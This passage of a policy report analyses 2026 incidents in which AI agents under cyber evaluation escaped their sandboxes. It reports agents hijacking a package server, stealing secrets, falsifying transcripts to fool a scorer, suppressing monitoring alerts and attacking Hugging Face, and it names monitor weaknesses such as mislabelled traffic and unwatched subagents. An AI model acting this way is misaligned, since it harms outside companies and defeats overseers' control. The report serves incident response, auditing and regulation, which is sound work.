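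| July 17 | OpenAI knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face | Search OpenAI's outgoing traffic for Hugging Face's addresses |
| July 19 | Responders knew of unusual account activity around the package server | Pause everything connected to the server while they looked for the cause |

OpenAI wrote the list after the incident, so it fits these events well. But most of the rows would also follow from an older, simpler rule that an agent in a sealed environment must not reach the internet.

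California sued OpenAI over the attack in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped, and that by its own account it learned of the loss of control only from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, the company raised its own alarm on July 19 and contacted Hugging Face the next day. No court has ruled on the allegations. The June 27 alarm is awkward for OpenAI in either version, because OpenAI's responders had understood much of the problem three weeks before July 19. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab".

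### Slow to notice or slow to stop

AISI's security monitoring raised an alarm on the morning of July 28 after detecting data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reading the agent's record within minutes and found malicious code that the agent had submitted to a real project. According to AISI, staff had ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. They also disabled internal access to the institute's most capable models.

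Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on suspicion, the same day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet and a day before it identified the incidents.

Both organizations had been much slower to notice the problem than to act on it:

| Case | From the start of the activity to the alarm | From the alarm to the stop |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, takeover of the package server | About a day | Eight days |
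| OpenAI, return to the internet in July | Eleven days | Five and a half hours |
| AISI | Up to three days | Less than an hour |
| Anthropic, counting from the January incident | About six months | The same day |

Better monitoring shortens the delay before an alarm, and a stop rule shortens the delay between the alarm and the stop. An organization that reports only how fast it reacted to the alarm leaves out the earlier period, when most of the harm may have occurred. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI said it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads". Tests of hacking skill with the classifiers off should have been in that group.

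The comparison also favors AISI because its staff found a real project already under attack, whereas OpenAI's responders in June had seen activity only inside the research environment. The day of the week may also have mattered. AISI's alarm came on a Tuesday morning, while June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends. The last alarm reached OpenAI at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where it is headquartered.

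### What should trigger a stop

Stopping a whole evaluation over every odd command would make testing impossible, so a stop rule needs levels of severity. Each level should specify what staff do immediately and who may let the work continue, for example:

| Level | Example | Immediate action | Who may let it continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | An agent repeats a request that the environment refused | Keep the run going and review it the same day | The evaluation team |
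| Serious | An agent probes its sandbox or writes where another run can read | Freeze that run and the runs that share services with it | The on-call responder, after consulting the evaluation team |
| Critical | An agent reaches an outside system without permission, gains administrator rights over shared equipment, or works with another run | Stop every run of that evaluation and every other run that uses the same services | A named senior person outside the research team |

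The levels should describe what happened, because intent is hard to establish. Responders on June 27 did not need to know whether the agents meant harm. It was enough that an agent had used a package server to contact other agents without authorization.

Outside events should also trigger a response. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, even though none of Anthropic's own alarms had gone off. Hugging Face's announcement of July 16 gave OpenAI a similar reason to respond.

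### Who may stop a run, and who may restart it

It is unclear from OpenAI's account who made the final decision on June 27. The on-call staff "advised" that no stop was required, so either somebody else made the decision or nobody formally did. In August, OpenAI was still planning to clarify who makes decisions about pausing work, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and restoring service. It had not publicly named a person or role with the authority to stop an evaluation.

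The on-call responder should be able to halt any evaluation alone, at any hour, without having to justify a false alarm afterwards. Restarting it should require approval from someone senior who neither runs the evaluation nor needs its results for a release. A supplier's duty officer needs the same power to halt evaluations on the supplier's machines, and the developer should be able to suspend the API key from its side.

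Security responders often can't tell the hacking an evaluation calls for from a real incident, but researchers can help them do so once the agents have been stopped. Pausing first is safer because an unnecessary pause can be reversed and the theft of a password can't.

Authority to stop an evaluation is also of little use if the person who holds it doesn't get the necessary information. A written record for each evaluation, open to everyone authorized to stop or restart it, would have shown OpenAI's leaders that the July outage was the third warning, after those in May and June.

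### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most severe alerts page staff day and night, and anyone paged can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't establish conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

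Under the new rule, a run may continue after an alarm only if staff can show that the alarm was false. The June run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the new rule would not have allowed the run to continue.

The rule still allows the same mistake. A responder could call a real port sweep a false alarm because hacking tests involve port sweeps. To prevent this, OpenAI could define an alarm as false only if the event did not happen or the written scope of the test allowed it.

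If each step takes the full 30 minutes, agents have an hour before they are paused. On July 19, the pause would have come by 13:03 UTC, 100 minutes before the stored secrets were stolen, according to OpenAI's timeline. But responders did not yet know that the alarm came from ExploitGym, so they would have had to pause everything that used the package server. An hour is also too long for some attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 began downloading a real company's user data within about 25 minutes of starting its attack, so an automatic control has to block the clearest violations before anyone reads the alert.

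When OpenAI published the rule on August 26, the company still relied on people to answer the page and carry out the pause. It was working on a system that would end an evaluation if nobody responded quickly. It was also developing its severity levels and a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of work, type of agent or task.

### Shutting down without destroying the evidence

A developer needs that last tool because it can't stop runs it hasn't found. OpenAI blocked new ExploitGym launches by July 20, and by July 23 it believed it had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but on July 29 it found and shut down another version. Any shutdown tool therefore depends on a current list of where each model is running, including at suppliers.

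Stopping the harness may not stop what the agents have started. During the attack on Hugging Face, a program that agents had planted on the company's servers checked for new commands every five seconds. Responders have to cut the network connections first and then freeze the machines to preserve their memory and disks. Deleting a container is quicker, but it destroys the evidence, and the run can't resume if the alarm was false.

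Once investigators have copies, they can revoke every credential the agents could have reached. On July 13, agents at OpenAI stole the key that the package server used to sign its administrator logins. An agent with such a key can make itself a new administrator whenever responders delete the old account, so responders have to replace the key too, along with the 956 secrets that agents read. Because those secrets included credentials for the monitoring system, responders should check its alarms against a separate record and coordinate through accounts that the affected environment can't reach.

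Investigators may need an AI model to read the evidence. In its public notice, OpenAI (2026) says that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with its own open-source models when OpenAI's team contacted it. A commercial model with cyber safeguards might block this work, because the records of an attack contain the same commands as the attack itself. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives defenders access to its models' cyber abilities. Other organizations should arrange such access in advance or keep a capable open model ready.

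### What false alarms cost

A pause is worth its cost if

p × H > C,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, H is the harm that a pause would prevent, and C is the cost of pausing. If halting an evaluation for a few hours costs $20,000 and a break-in would cause $5 million in harm, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real problem exceeds 0.4 percent. Most of that harm would fall on outsiders, so a developer that counts only its own losses will pause too rarely.

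OpenAI's own losses were also large. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reports that OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. Pausing ExploitGym in June would almost certainly have led to smaller losses.

The time lost to a false alarm depends heavily on how much of the evaluation it stops. Suppose 20,000 runs produce 200 false alarms, each of which takes half an hour to resolve. If each alarm pauses only one run, the program loses 100 hours of run time, a negligible share of the total. If each alarm stops the whole evaluation and none overlap, everything stops for a total of more than four days, and staff under pressure to finish would soon start dismissing alarms.

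Filtering alarms before they reach a person reduces this burden. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before the human response, in this order: probes that look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, classifiers that check every token require roughly 20 percent more computing.

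Each filter can also discard a real problem. If the three later layers each remove 80 percent of false alarms, they reduce 200 false alarms to about two. But if each layer passes on 90 percent of real problems and their errors are independent, only 73 percent (0.9³) of the real problems flagged by the first layer reach a person. A critical event, such as a connection to an outside server, should therefore pause the run immediately and go through the filters afterwards.

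### Telling the people affected

Someone has to warn the owners of any system an agent has entered, because they can't replace a stolen password they don't know about. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday, July 24, and notified Irregular and two of the three affected organizations on Monday, July 27. As of July 30, it had not managed to reach the third. The other two had already been exposed for months, and the delay extended that by a weekend.

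OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20, the day it found the stolen credentials, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day. By then, according to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. An earlier warning would have spared Hugging Face some of the work of investigating an unknown attacker. OpenAI later found that agents had also used accounts on other services, and promised to notify those services' owners directly.

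The first notice should go out within hours and can be short. It needs to list the affected accounts, the times, the addresses the agents used, the credentials to replace and someone who will answer questions. Explaining why the agents did it can wait. When agents have acted on a public platform, its operator can help notify the people they contacted, as GitHub did for AISI.

A public account also lets other developers look for the same problem, as Anthropic did in July. In September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme for such accounts. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months.

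### When testing may resume

OpenAI restarted on July 7, two days after responders opened the incident. After their later incidents, Anthropic took 39 days to announce that outside cyber evaluations had resumed, and AISI took 65 days to announce that most of its testing could resume. Two days were too few to learn what the agents had been doing on the package server, though a long pause does not prove that an organization has fixed the problem.

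Before a restart, the developer should be able to explain how the agents escaped and why they tried. It should have removed every account, key and file the agents left behind, and the same model should have failed to escape from the repaired environment. Monitoring that would catch a repeat has to be running before the first agent starts. On July 7, OpenAI had repaired the known flaws, but agents could still exchange messages and the chain-of-thought monitors were off.

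OpenAI has since become more cautious and approves each type of work separately, with conditions on the environment, network, prompt, monitoring and review. When OpenAI published its technical report, it still had ExploitGym disabled internally and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber evaluations. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The same requirement should apply to evaluations run with the safeguards off.

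An evaluation should restart with a small batch of runs. OpenAI planned smaller evaluations before resuming its largest training run, and the same approach would have suited ExploitGym in July. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents that month, roughly 6 percent of them joined a message board. If the same share of agents were inclined to join one after a restart, a first batch of 50 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one such agent (1 − 0.94^50). But agents in a small batch have fewer others to find, so a first batch without incident would justify only a somewhat larger second batch, not a jump to tens of thousands of runs.

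## What do laws and security standards require?

OpenAI did not need a regulator's permission to restart ExploitGym in July. Laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to describe how they manage very large risks and to report serious harm afterwards. They contain little about the machines developers use to test models.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and adds duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. The US government has a voluntary framework for getting access to models before their release. RAND, a research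 organization, has defined security levels for protecting model weights.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach a model still being tested? | Does it cover a supplier's systems? | Who must receive an incident report, and how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | In part: the Act exempts testing before release, but the code covers development | Only through the developer's own duties | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
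| California's SB 53 | In force | Yes, for risk management and incident reports | Only through the developer's own duties | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery; a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Probably, since incident reports must mention internal use | Probably only through the developer's own duties | A new state office, within 72 hours |
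| US pre-release access | Voluntary, with few public details | Yes, up to 30 days before release | No published rule | No published rule |
| RAND's security levels | Voluntary | Yes, once the model has weights to steal | Only if the supplier holds the weights | Nobody |

### Models that are still being tested

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Signatories to the code, however, agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including its development. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signing is one way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, and that signatories must give the AI Office a framework for managing risk.

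OpenAI could argue that the Act did not cover the unreleased research model behind the main intrusions at Hugging Face. That argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, because OpenAI sells a version of it. The European Commission could not have fined OpenAI over either model at the time, because its power to do so began on August 2, about three weeks after the attack.

California's law applies earlier in a model's life. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a large enough model, and the risks it must manage include those from development and internal use. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other risks, a model getting around oversight inside the company. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

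California requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new model, but giving a model to someone else mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment. This exception is reasonable because the report will describe the results of those evaluations. However, it also lets a developer send a supplier an unreleased model with its safeguards off without publishing anything about the supplier's environment.

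SB 53 places no duties on the supplier unless the supplier also trains frontier models. The developer's framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the required section on cybersecurity concerns theft of, or tampering with, unreleased weights. Irregular's ranges could have met every rule about weights and still had an open internet connection. The law's whistleblower protection also covers only a frontier developer's employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer at Irregular who noticed the connection would have had to rely on other laws.

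The federal framework comes from a June 2026 executive order that called for voluntary government access and said it did not require licensing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework works as a license in practice, partly because the Commerce Department used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Early access may help the government find dangerous abilities, but every new government tester needs a sealed environment, as AISI's incident showed.

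### Which incidents count

SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

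A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Public accounts of the 2026 evaluation incidents describe no injuries and nothing on that scale, so only the fourth definition could apply.

That definition fits the incidents poorly. At AISI, Mythos 5 deceived a software maintainer, not its developer. At Irregular, the models used a connection that was already open. OpenAI's case comes closest, because agents evaded the company's network controls and falsified parts of their transcripts to fool the scorer. The law excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. OpenAI could still argue that its agents' conduct did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer may therefore have a reasonable argument that it need not report to California even when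 it loses control of hundreds of agents and they break into another company's production systems.

The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymized summaries, starting in 2027.

The EU code suits such incidents better because it requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if no one was hurt. The deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

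New York will have the shortest general reporting deadline. Its act allows 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The governor signed amendments in March that brought the act closer to California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that they also gave the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. The department could use this power to make clear that an attack on an outside company during a test is reportable. The act gives private parties no right to sue, according to a summary by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not enforce it.

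If all three deadlines had applied to OpenAI, counting from July 20, when it linked its agents to the attack, it would have had to report to New York by July 23, to the EU by July 25 and to California by August 4. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on July 21, before any of these deadlines. A bigger weakness is that California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers an incident, and Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August. SB 53 sets no minimum for logging or reviewing evaluations, so a developer that never checks its logs may never discover an incident it would have to report.

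California's reports also go to the state, and SB 53 does not require the developer to warn the company that its model attacked.

### What RAND's security levels are for

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 2 should stop professionals looking for easy targets. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, quotes the definitions of the higher levels. A system at Level 3 can likely stop "cybercrime syndicates or insider threats". Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-level attackers, and Level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. The essay puts frontier companies at roughly Level 3.

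All five levels address theft of the weights. A model can attack an outside company from a test range without moving its weights, so some of the best protections against theft do little to stop such an attack. One example is a cap on outgoing traffic, which Anthropic uses. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the cap is one megabyte per second, copying them out would take about 23 days, long enough for someone to notice, but a two-kilobyte message containing a stolen password would leave in two milliseconds.

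Other protections hinder both agents and thieves. For example, Anthropic lets only approved programs run on some of its systems.

The insider at Level 3 is a person who misuses legitimate access. A model under test also starts inside, but it may be as skilled as the attackers that Levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop, and thousands of copies can work at once. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recognizes that an internal model could become an insider threat, for example by copying itself out of the company. It proposes stronger security, enough at minimum to stop state-level attackers, for internal models that are more dangerous than the company's released ones, such as versions without safeguards. This would help decide which evaluations need the strongest isolation, but it would not address the danger to third parties without a separate requirement to control what the model can reach.

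In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its standard catalog of security controls to AI, including single-agent and multi-agent systems. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on securing agents. Both projects could produce controls that evaluators can use, such as limits on an agent's permissions, but neither has set rules for environments in which the agent's task is to break into computers.

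### California's suit against OpenAI

California has so far relied on older and broader laws. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court for unfair competition and public nuisance. Neither claim requires 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage.

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards while training and testing its models, and that it did so in an environment with known flaws and without proper oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI had meanwhile assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control. Removing a classifier for a capability test is normal and often necessary, so that allegation is weak by itself. It is stronger when combined with the claims that OpenAI did not make sure its remaining protections worked and told the public that they did.

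According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the incidents were or what OpenAI counts as a loss of control. The attorney general says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages.

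California wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up profits from the alleged practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million, 400 times as much, so the court order probably matters more than the fines.

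OpenAI defended itself by pointing to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its notices to affected organizations. It also said it would keep working with the attorney general's office. OpenAI is right that other labs share the problem, but that does not address the allegation that it misled people about its own precautions.

Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Boone notes that Bonta cites an October report in which OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude it is safer to publish less. Confidential reports to a regulator reduce that risk, but they keep the information from other developers who could use it to check their own systems.

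The suit is at an early stage. On November 23, The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported further criticism from Bonta but no action by the court. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) also announced a subpoena over the same attack. In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

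### What makes mandatory standards work

Lawsuits can penalize poor security only after the damage is done. In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for better approaches in seven US security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found four elements that mattered: an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear security requirements, checks on whether companies meet them, and penalties or other ways to enforce them. Regimes weak in one of these had more frequent security gaps.

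SB 53 has penalties and an office that receives reports, but it is weak on standards and inspection. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Developers write their own frameworks, and the law does not provide for inspection of evaluation environments.

Mitch and colleagues compare four possible regimes for strengthening AI security. The strictest is a new federal law with inspections, government break-in tests and the power to suspend operations. They rate it highest for security and compliance, but also most burdensome for industry. Certification by an industry group would be cheaper, but companies could stay out, and the group might weaken its standards to attract them. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, since none of the AI regimes exists yet. The study focuses on protecting AI systems from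 theft, misuse and compromise, so a regime based on it would need an additional requirement to protect outsiders from the model.

### The case against fixing technical rules too early

Strict requirements can hold back innovation and keep small firms out, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge. Requirements in this field can also become outdated before they take effect. A rule from 2025 might sensibly have banned direct internet access from the sandbox. OpenAI's environment in July 2026 would probably have complied, because its agents got out through the package server. Developers would have spent money proving that they complied, and some would have taken compliance as proof of safety.

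Lawmakers also revise rules slowly. Under SB 53, a state department reviews a few of the law's definitions once a year but can only recommend changes. By contrast, one new generation of models was enough to defeat Zero Energy.

Leaving the details to developers can result in vague commitments. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and plans for dealing with loss of control were especially thin. The scores measure what companies wrote in 2025, not what they did, and some may have improved their frameworks since. Much of the vagueness was avoidable, since a company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have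 scored 54 percent.

California's law may even encourage large developers to promise as little as possible in their frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by setting required results in law and leaving methods to guidance that experts can update quickly. A law could require, for example, that an agent reach only approved systems, that the developer test this for each new model, and that the same duties apply when the model runs on a supplier's machines. It would not need to specify containers, virtual machines or any particular firewall. RAND's principle of matching requirements to risk and capacity would also allow less paperwork for small suppliers.

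The argument for waiting is weakest for incident reports, because a developer can tell a company within a day that an agent has stolen its passwords, whatever technology the sandbox uses.

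## Can outsiders verify that the controls work?

California's frontier AI law does not provide for inspections of evaluation environments, so outsiders usually need a developer's consent to check its controls. Since March 2026, outside researchers have worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their published work has mostly covered monitoring, model behavior and the pace of research, with little on whether test environments are sealed.

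### Who can inspect what

An internal audit department is part of the company but reports to its board rather than to the managers whose work it checks. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) separate audits of models from audits of the surrounding systems and of the company's decision-making. An evaluation environment is one of those systems. Internal auditors can test whether its logs record what matters, whether alerts reach someone, and whether responders can shut it down under real conditions. Reading the company's policies is not enough, because the company may not act on them. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident procedures but left known flaws unpatched.

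In a third-party audit, an outside organization checks the developer's claims against non-public evidence and gives a conclusion that others can rely on. Embedded assessors are outsiders who work at the developer with access much like an employee's, so they can follow up on surprises more easily. An investigation after an incident reconstructs a particular failure.

| Form | Live sandbox tests | Permission settings and egress rules | Supplier records | Main weakness |
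|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Yes, if the board approves them | Yes | Whatever the developer's contracts entitle it to | The auditors work for the company |
| Third-party audit | Only if the terms include them | Usually documents and samples | Contracts, certificates and past incidents | The auditors may see only a sample, at one time |
| Embedded assessment | Yes, including escape attempts by the developer's own models | Live settings and the history of changes | The developer's copies; tests on a supplier's machines need the supplier's consent | The developer can usually withdraw access |
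| Investigation after an incident | A reconstruction, if the environment still exists | The settings at the time, if someone kept them | Logs from both companies | It starts after the harm |

Supplier records are a problem for all four. Anthropic's employees did not know that the connection at Irregular was open, so an assessor with the same access could have missed it too. A developer that invites assessors in should therefore make sure they have the right to test suppliers' ranges.

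### What an auditor could conclude about a sealed range

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January. The levels indicate how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. At the lowest, the auditor largely accepts what the company says, while the highest is meant to detect deliberate deception. Applied to the claim "our test ranges are sealed", they would work roughly like this:

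| Level | What the auditor gets | Possible conclusion | What could still be wrong | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks or a few months of API access, with some documents and interviews | The company's documents describe sealed ranges, and nothing obvious contradicts them | The documents may not match the machines | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months of access to staff, incident records and samples of logs; the auditor repeats some of the company's tests | The sampled ranges were sealed when tested | Ranges outside the sample; later changes | $1 million or more |
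| AAL-3 | Years of access to any system, with continuous monitoring | Tests found every range sealed, and monitoring should reveal a change that opens one | Tampering with the monitoring; unknown flaws | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Several audit teams, unannounced inspections and logs that reveal tampering | The same, even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors | Flaws and tricks that nobody knows about yet | Several million dollars a year |

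Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain. They want every frontier developer to begin with AAL-1 and the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January they expected AAL-2 to become practical by mid-2026 and the two higher levels no earlier than 2027.

An AAL-1 auditor who had asked Anthropic about its ranges in June would probably have received a written statement that was sincere but false. An AAL-2 auditor would have found the open connection only if the sample included Irregular's machines. If a developer and its suppliers have 40 ranges and two are open, an auditor who tests ten at random has a 56 percent chance of missing both (30/40 × 29/39). Since a connection test is quick, the auditor should test all 40.

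The higher levels mainly add protection against a company that lies. OpenAI's package server had flaws that the company did not know about, so even an AAL-4 auditor could have confirmed everything OpenAI said and still missed them. Continuous monitoring might have caught the agents using the flaws, but only after they had begun.

"Sealed" is therefore too broad a claim for an auditor to certify. An auditor could test a narrower claim, such as "On November 3, no unapproved connection succeeded from any of our 40 ranges, and the model we are about to test failed to escape in 300 attempts." Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends building assessments around safety claims that outsiders can verify or disprove. Brundage and colleagues add that a finding should lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, much as a change to the model or its tools cancels a pre-run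 approval.

### Assessors inside the company

Tests of a finished model can't show how its developer contains it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. Changing one setting made the system mislabel an agent's traffic, which was then much less likely to reach a monitor. The system also missed the work of subagents entirely. METR said an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would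 have had great difficulty finding the labeling flaw.

In September, Charnock and colleagues proposed extending embedded assessments to security controls. Assessors could tell capable models to try to break out of the sandboxes the developer uses. They could also check whether an agent that takes over a package server or harness can go further, and how long a successful escape goes unnoticed. They would review which websites, tools and credentials each agent can access, and who approved any increase in that access. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tried this.

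Developers have reasons to resist outside verification. A list of sandbox settings, access controls and permitted connections would help an attacker plan a break-in, so Charnock and colleagues expect some developers to withhold it even from assessors on site. Assessors may also overhear unrelated secrets, and staff may tell assessors things they have not told management.

Legal risk also deters developers from agreeing to outside assessments. An assessor might find a failure in a control that the company had publicly praised, and a court could later demand the assessor's records. A US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and California is already using OpenAI's own disclosures against it. As long as assessments are voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them.

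Charnock and colleagues suggest giving assessors company laptops and escorts, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor. They think developers will largely have to accept the legal and reputational risk, since an assessment gives little assurance if it can't uncover anything embarrassing.

Secrecy is a weaker objection to a connection test than to a full review. An assessor can run the test from inside a range and publish only whether any unapproved connection succeeded, without copying any settings. Finding indirect routes requires a map of the services behind the range, but the assessor can study it on a company laptop in a locked room.

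Charnock and colleagues want assessors to be present continuously and to publish detailed reports at least every three months. Serious concerns that management does not resolve should go to the board. Where continuous access isn't possible yet, they recommend scheduled reviews and extra reviews after incidents. If a developer alone chooses the date, it can invite assessors when it expects good results. Unannounced visits would avoid this, although assessors would still need vetting and equipment in advance.

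### Six days at OpenAI

METR's investigation, with Redwood Research, of the Hugging Face attack is a useful test of how much outsiders can learn when a developer sets the terms. On July 29, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents' behavior between June 26 and July 13. OpenAI chose that period and added one of the questions, which asked whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behavior.

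The three investigators expected to spend two days on site. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators asked how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a larger set. In the end, they had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, and they interviewed nine researchers in some depth.

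The investigators could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI limited the report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning and removed some context about how the model was trained and used. METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the API credits for the analysis.

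Critics consider these terms far too narrow. The period covered left out the agents' first message boards in May and their takeover of an OpenAI cluster on July 19. The questions didn't cover how the behavior arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. Critics also point out that OpenAI could take credit for an independent investigation, yet refuse to invite METR again if it disliked the report. Some want investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

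METR said it accepted because its work depends on good relationships with developers and it did not want to discourage them from calling in outsiders after future incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns influenced judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. It also said that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had set a strong precedent.

METR's admission is a reason for caution about the report's tone and omissions, but a weaker reason to doubt its main findings, which embarrassed OpenAI and differed from the company's own account of the agents' motive. Outsiders still can't tell from the investigation whether OpenAI's controls now work. Its scope excluded the safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, so METR could not have confirmed that the new sandboxes were any better.

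### Wider terms, and what has come of them

The day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described a much broader kind of investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to record incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which companies' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

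The investigators would try to trace the behavior to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies address them. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter first investigations to establish basic facts. Its work at OpenAI fits that description.

Anthropic's terms for investigating the incidents at Irregular, which it announced in September, come closer to METR's proposal:

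| Term | METR's proposal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with extensions by agreement |
| Transcripts | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300, nearly all from July 7 to 13 | Access beyond the period of the incidents |
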